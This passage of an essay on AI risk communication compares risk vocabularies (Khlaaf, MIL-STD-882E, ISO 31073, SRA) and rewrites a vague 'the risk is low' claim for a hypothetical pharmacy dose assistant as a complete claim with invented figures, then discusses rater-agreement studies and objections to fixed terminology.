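Khlaaf proposes that developers of other AI systems do the same. The proposed description has five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the parts of the system where a problem could arise, protected characteristics such as age and race, and the assets at stake. Assessors work through these categories and ask what could go wrong when the categories combine.

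One of Khlaaf's examples is a program that looks for skin cancer. An assessor using the category of race would ask whose skin the training images showed. If few of them showed darker skin, the program may miss cancers in patients with darker skin, and an overall accuracy figure could hide this. For example, if the program finds 97 per cent of cancers in 950 patients with lighter skin but only 57 per cent in 50 patients with darker skin, it still finds 95 per cent overall.

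Stating a domain is much harder for a general-purpose model. Khlaaf lists 17 fields of application and 19 protected characteristics, which make 323 pairs before an assessor considers the other three categories. Other companies also build the model into products its developer has never seen. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standard way to list the components such a product depends on, or to say who is responsible where those components meet.

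The limits of the domain are also harder to detect. A car can use its cameras to check whether it is snowing, but a dose assistant intended only for adults has to work out that a question about "someone who weighs 12 kilos" is about a small child. Some users will leave the domain on purpose. Labelling a model "for lawful use only" does not stop criminals, so a claim about deliberate misuse has to cover whatever people can get the model to do, not just what its developer intended.

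Khlaaf proposes assessing each application separately. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design, not "generic" vehicles, and Khlaaf considers it unproductive to insist on first evaluating a general model for every conceivable task. This approach suits the pharmacy, which knows what its assistant is for. It helps less with a model that anyone can use for anything as soon as it is released. The developer of such a model could make claims about the dangers that arise in any application, such as help with weapons, and leave each customer to state the domain of its own product.

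### What existing vocabularies supply

No existing vocabulary covers the whole list, but several cover parts of it well. The US military standard *MIL-STD-882E* provides scales for severity and probability. Its highest severity category, "Catastrophic", covers a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. The standard describes each probability level twice, once for a single item and once for a whole fleet. A "Remote" event is unlikely in the life of one item, but can reasonably be expected to happen somewhere in the fleet.

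If an AI developer gives the chance of harm per conversation but not the number of conversations, readers know the risk of one conversation but can't work out the total risk. The standard also requires each programme to document any numerical definitions of probability it uses, which partly guards against vague labels.

The same label can still mean different things. In the standard's risk matrix, a hazard that could kill someone but is "Improbable" counts as a "Medium" risk. A U.S. Air Force supplement for its AEDC test complex groups the standard's "Medium" and "Low" risks as "Low". An engineer there could therefore correctly call a risk low when the standard rates it "Medium".

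The military scales also fit frontier AI poorly. One death and a million deaths both count as "Catastrophic". The standard defines a mishap as an event that causes *unintentional* harm, so an attack by someone misusing a model would not count. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide to the standard, notes that programmes must also assess hazards from AI and autonomy, but that requirement does not by itself cover deliberate attacks. Khlaaf's version of the severity scale adds harms such as manipulation, radicalisation and discrimination. But Khlaaf leaves estimating probabilities to later research, so the skin-cancer hazard is rated "Probable" without a numerical estimate.

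The Society for Risk Analysis's glossary does more to help people express confidence. Besides Kaplan's triplet, it includes a description of risk with three parts: the consequences, a measure of uncertainty about them, and the background knowledge behind both, including a judgement of how strong that knowledge is. If two analysts both put a risk at 1 per cent, one after 10,000 trials and the other on a hunch, a reader has much more reason to expect the second figure to change.

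The most useful terms for the decision itself are in ISO 31073, a general vocabulary of risk management, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces in full. ISO 31073 defines *risk acceptance* as an informed decision to take a particular risk, and a *risk owner* as someone with the accountability and authority to manage a risk. The risk owner need not be the person in danger. For example, the pharmacy's medical director could own the risk of an overdose that only customers face. However, the vocabulary has no entries for "harm" or "severity".

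The military standard gives a system's users a formal part in the decision. An authorised official must accept each known risk before anyone is exposed to it. If the risk is "Serious" or "High", a representative of the users, equal in rank to the official, must also agree. When a new system enters service, this representative is a command or agency formally designated by the military to speak for the users. In other cases, it is the command or agency responsible for the people exposed to the risk. The public has no such representative. The glossary of the 1996 report on risk decisions, from the National Academies Press, comes closer to including the public. Its definition of "broadly based deliberation" calls for the participation, or at least the representation, of the relevant interests and values as well as expertise.

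Terms for evidence about AI are newer. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia and Zhu, 2024) distinguishes *verification*, which checks whether a system meets its stated requirements, from *validation*, which checks whether it meets its users' needs. A dose assistant that always repeats the leaflet correctly could pass verification but fail validation if customers misunderstand the leaflet. The framework also separates the model from the complete system and counts red teaming as one form of testing.

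Two more recent proposals concern what evaluators should disclose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. It responds to the fact that developers often publish results from private tests with little documentation. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluators' access by what they can do with the model, what they learn about it and how much time they get. It defines access levels that correspond to the requirements of the EU's code of practice. A developer could use these levels to state briefly how much access evaluators had.

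| | ISO 31073 | Society for Risk Analysis | *MIL-STD-882E* | Xia and Zhu | Khlaaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions of use | The organisation's context | No set form | Intended use and environment | Notes that they matter | Five categories |
| Severity | Not defined | Defined, no scale | Four levels | No scale | Four levels, adapted for AI |
| Probability | Defined, no scale | Several interpretations | Six levels | No scale | Labels, but no way to estimate them |
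| Evidence and confidence | Little | Strength of knowledge | Prefers data to descriptions | Types of evaluation | Little |
| Decision | Criteria, acceptance and owner | Defines acceptance | Official, with users' agreement for higher risks | Roles, including those affected | Little |

A company could assemble most of a complete claim from these sources, but it would have to reconcile their definitions first. The military standard defines safety as freedom from conditions that can cause harm, while the Society for Risk Analysis defines "safe" as "without unacceptable risk". A pharmacy assistant that could cause an overdose, however rarely, is not safe by the military definition. Organisations often settle such conflicts for themselves. The British product safety regulator, OPSS, wrote its own lexicon because "risk", "hazard" and "harm" each have several definitions. The lexicon helps its staff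 understand one another, but it gives outsiders another set of definitions to learn.

### Rewriting "the risk is low"

Here is what the developer's sentence might look like as a complete claim. Every figure is invented.

| Item | The claim |
|---|---|
| System and version | Dose assistant 2.3, with access to product leaflets but not to patient records |
| Conditions of use | Adults in Britain ask in English about non-prescription medicines for themselves |
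| Hazard and scenario | The assistant recommends too high a dose, and the customer takes it |
| Who may be harmed | The 500,000 customers who use it each year; people over 75 are a tenth of them but would suffer 6 in 10 of the injuries |
| Severity | The customer needs hospital treatment |
| Probability | About 10 cases a year, in 2 million conversations |
| Baseline | 8 cases a year among the same customers if they use leaflets and a telephone line instead |
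| Safeguards assumed | A filter sends questions about children, pregnancy and prescription medicines to a pharmacist |
| Evidence | Eight pharmacists, paid by the developer, used the finished product for ten weeks. They asked 12,000 typical questions and got 6 dangerous answers. They did not try to trick it or test long conversations |
| Confidence | Up to about 20 cases a year, if 1 in 100 dangerous answers puts someone in hospital; that share is a guess |
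| Acceptance criterion | No more than 15 cases a year |
| Who set it and who decides | The chain's directors set it, and its medical director decides; no customers took part |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2027, or earlier if the model, the filter or the permitted uses change |

The estimate of 10 cases comes from multiplying the number of conversations by the share of dangerous answers and by the share of those that lead to hospital treatment:

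2,000,000 × 6/12,000 × 1/100 = 10

The pharmacists found only six dangerous answers, so the true rate could be higher than the one they observed. If the questions were independent and representative, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is about 1 in 1,000 answers. That is twice the observed rate and would give 20 cases.

The rewriting reveals several disagreements that the word "low" hid. The best estimate of 10 is within the directors' limit of 15, but the upper bound of 20 exceeds it. A manager who goes by the best estimate will approve the assistant, but a regulator who wants strong evidence that the limit holds will refuse. Both can accept every figure in the table and still disagree about who should bear the uncertainty.

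The share of dangerous answers that lead to hospital treatment, guessed here at 1 in 100, is a question of fact. If a doctor thinks the share is 1 in 20, the estimate rises from 10 cases to 50, far above the limit. A study of how customers respond to bad advice might settle this, but asking the assistant more questions would not.

Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the baseline. The assistant adds only two cases a year to the eight that would happen anyway, so the developer can call the marginal risk low. But Ziosi and colleagues mention a European transport rule under which a new system must not bring more risk than existing ones. The assistant would fail that test, because the total rises from eight cases a year to ten.

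A group that represents elderly people might object even if the total were acceptable. Six cases among 50,000 customers over 75 is a yearly risk of about 1 in 8,300, while four cases among the other 450,000 is about 1 in 112,500. The older customers' risk is more than 13 times as high, and the directors' criterion sets no separate limit on it.

A security engineer might say this was not red teaming, because the pharmacists asked ordinary questions and nobody played an opponent. The developer might reply that red teaming includes any structured search for faults. They no longer need to agree on the term before discussing the product, because both can see that nobody tried to trick the assistant and can ask whether somebody should.

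### Do readers classify the same case alike?

To test a vocabulary, researchers could give it to independent readers from several professions, along with a set of written cases, some of them borderline. The readers would classify the cases without consulting each other, then do so again some months later. Another group would do the same without the vocabulary. If the vocabulary works, the readers who have it should agree more often about what each claim means. A good vocabulary should still leave them free to disagree about whether to accept the risk.

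The widely used Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates weaknesses in software from 0 to 10, with labels from "None" to "Critical". Under its specification, the score should not depend on who does the scoring. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues surveyed 196 users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) and found that they applied several CVSS categories inconsistently, even to very common weaknesses. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same weaknesses again, and 68 per cent of this group gave different severity ratings than before.

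That figure counts people rather than ratings, and the researchers had planned for each person to rate four weaknesses. If each of a person's four ratings independently has a 25 per cent chance of changing, the chance that at least one changes is 68 per cent (1 − 0.75⁴). Individual ratings may therefore be steadier than they first appear. But even a one-in-four chance of changing a rating is a serious problem for a scale that companies use to decide which faults to repair first.

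Wunder and colleagues found that errors were more closely related to the scale's own categories than to users' experience or knowledge of the documentation, which 30 per cent of users had never read. This suggests that clearer categories would help more than better training. Although 85 per cent of users considered the system inconsistent, 80 per cent still found it useful.

Studies of AI incidents and reports often find better agreement, but the result depends on how researchers measure it. For *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), two coders compared 94 AI incidents with companies' earlier warnings to investors. They agreed in 88 per cent of cases when deciding whether a warning was specific, general or about a different harm, and in 98 per cent when deciding only whether it described the harm at all.

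The second result looks much better, but each coder answered "yes" in 89 of the 94 cases, so two people giving "yes" that often at random would agree about 90 per cent of the time. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.979 − 0.899) ÷ (1 − 0.899) ≈ 0.79

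Kappa was also 0.79 for the three-way choice, so the simpler question produced no more agreement beyond chance than the harder one. If a vocabulary rated nearly every risk "low", simple agreement would be very high, but readers would learn almost nothing from the ratings.

Small tests can also make a vocabulary look better than it is. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that its author and an engineer at Meta independently sorted 20 incidents and agreed on all of them, and calls this strong evidence that its categories are clear. But two people who agree on only 86 per cent of cases in the long run would have about a 5 per cent chance of agreeing on 20 in a row. Two specialists in the same field may also share assumptions that a lawyer or a nurse would not.

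*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) used a larger group of readers, sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research, to rate reports on AI evaluations. Pairs of volunteers gave exactly the same rating in 333 of 390 judgements and were within one point of each other in 375. The volunteers were judging what the reports disclosed, so this agreement is encouraging for the part of a claim that describes evidence.

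Harm may be more difficult to classify. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three authors used their own list of terms to describe five AI security incidents. They agreed fairly well overall but differed most about the type of harm, where two of them had much less background than the third. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), coders classified 150 incidents involving children and AI. Agreement was acceptable on the kind of harm, but only moderate on how the system had failed and on which incidents to flag as worst cases. An authority that used such flags to decide which incidents to investigate first would get a somewhat different list from each coder.

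These studies tested how people sort incidents, software faults and documents. A developer and a regulator who read the same claim about a future risk also have different interests, which may make them disagree more about what it means. The test would therefore be more informative if its readers included people who stand to gain or lose from the answer.

### Objections to a fixed vocabulary

One objection is that fixed terms could freeze a young field. If a law in 2023 had defined red teaming as typing requests into a chatbot, developers could have kept complying through chat tests even after their models began to act on websites on their own. Existing vocabularies do allow for change. ISO 31073 warns that specialists may need to replace its terms with their own, and the Society for Risk Analysis plans to update its glossary from time to time. Fixing the list of questions while leaving the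 names of methods open also helps, because a question such as "Who tested it, with what access, and for how long?" applies equally to a model that uses websites and one that only chats.

A standard may also favour the people who write it. Large companies can pay staff to sit on committees for years, while patients' groups usually can't. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may exploit the definitions and thresholds in systems for classifying AI. The choice of boundary can matter a lot. California's definition of a catastrophic risk counts each incident separately, so ten incidents that each killed 40 people and did little other damage would all fall outside it, although 400 people would have died.

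Public funding for other participants and a published record of who proposed each definition would both reduce this advantage. The advantage would remain without a standard, because companies would often interpret the vague terms themselves. But a bad definition in a law can be harder to challenge than a vague phrase in a company's report, since the company can answer that it has complied with the law.

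Filling in 13 entries also takes time, and a long form can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. A developer might hide the guess about hospital treatment in a table that looks scientific. A shorter form may be enough for routine decisions, as long as it labels guesses and allows "unknown" as an answer.

The most difficult objection is that definitions can hide disputes about values. The military standard puts a death and a $10 million loss in the same category, which is a moral judgement that an engineer filling in the form may never notice. The Society for Risk Analysis distinguishes *interpretative ambiguity*, which is disagreement about what a result means, from *normative ambiguity*, which is disagreement about which values to protect or where to set a limit. A definition can resolve interpretative ambiguity, but if it appears to resolve normative ambiguity, whoever wrote it has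 probably made the choice for everyone else.

A vocabulary can avoid some of these choices by recording deaths, injuries and money separately, and by requiring an acceptance criterion without specifying what it should be. It could also allow more than one criterion per claim. For example, the pharmacy's directors might enter a limit of 15 cases a year, and a patients' group might enter a limit of 8. Readers would then see that the estimate of 10 is within the directors' limit but above the patients' group's limit, and that the medical director has to choose between them.
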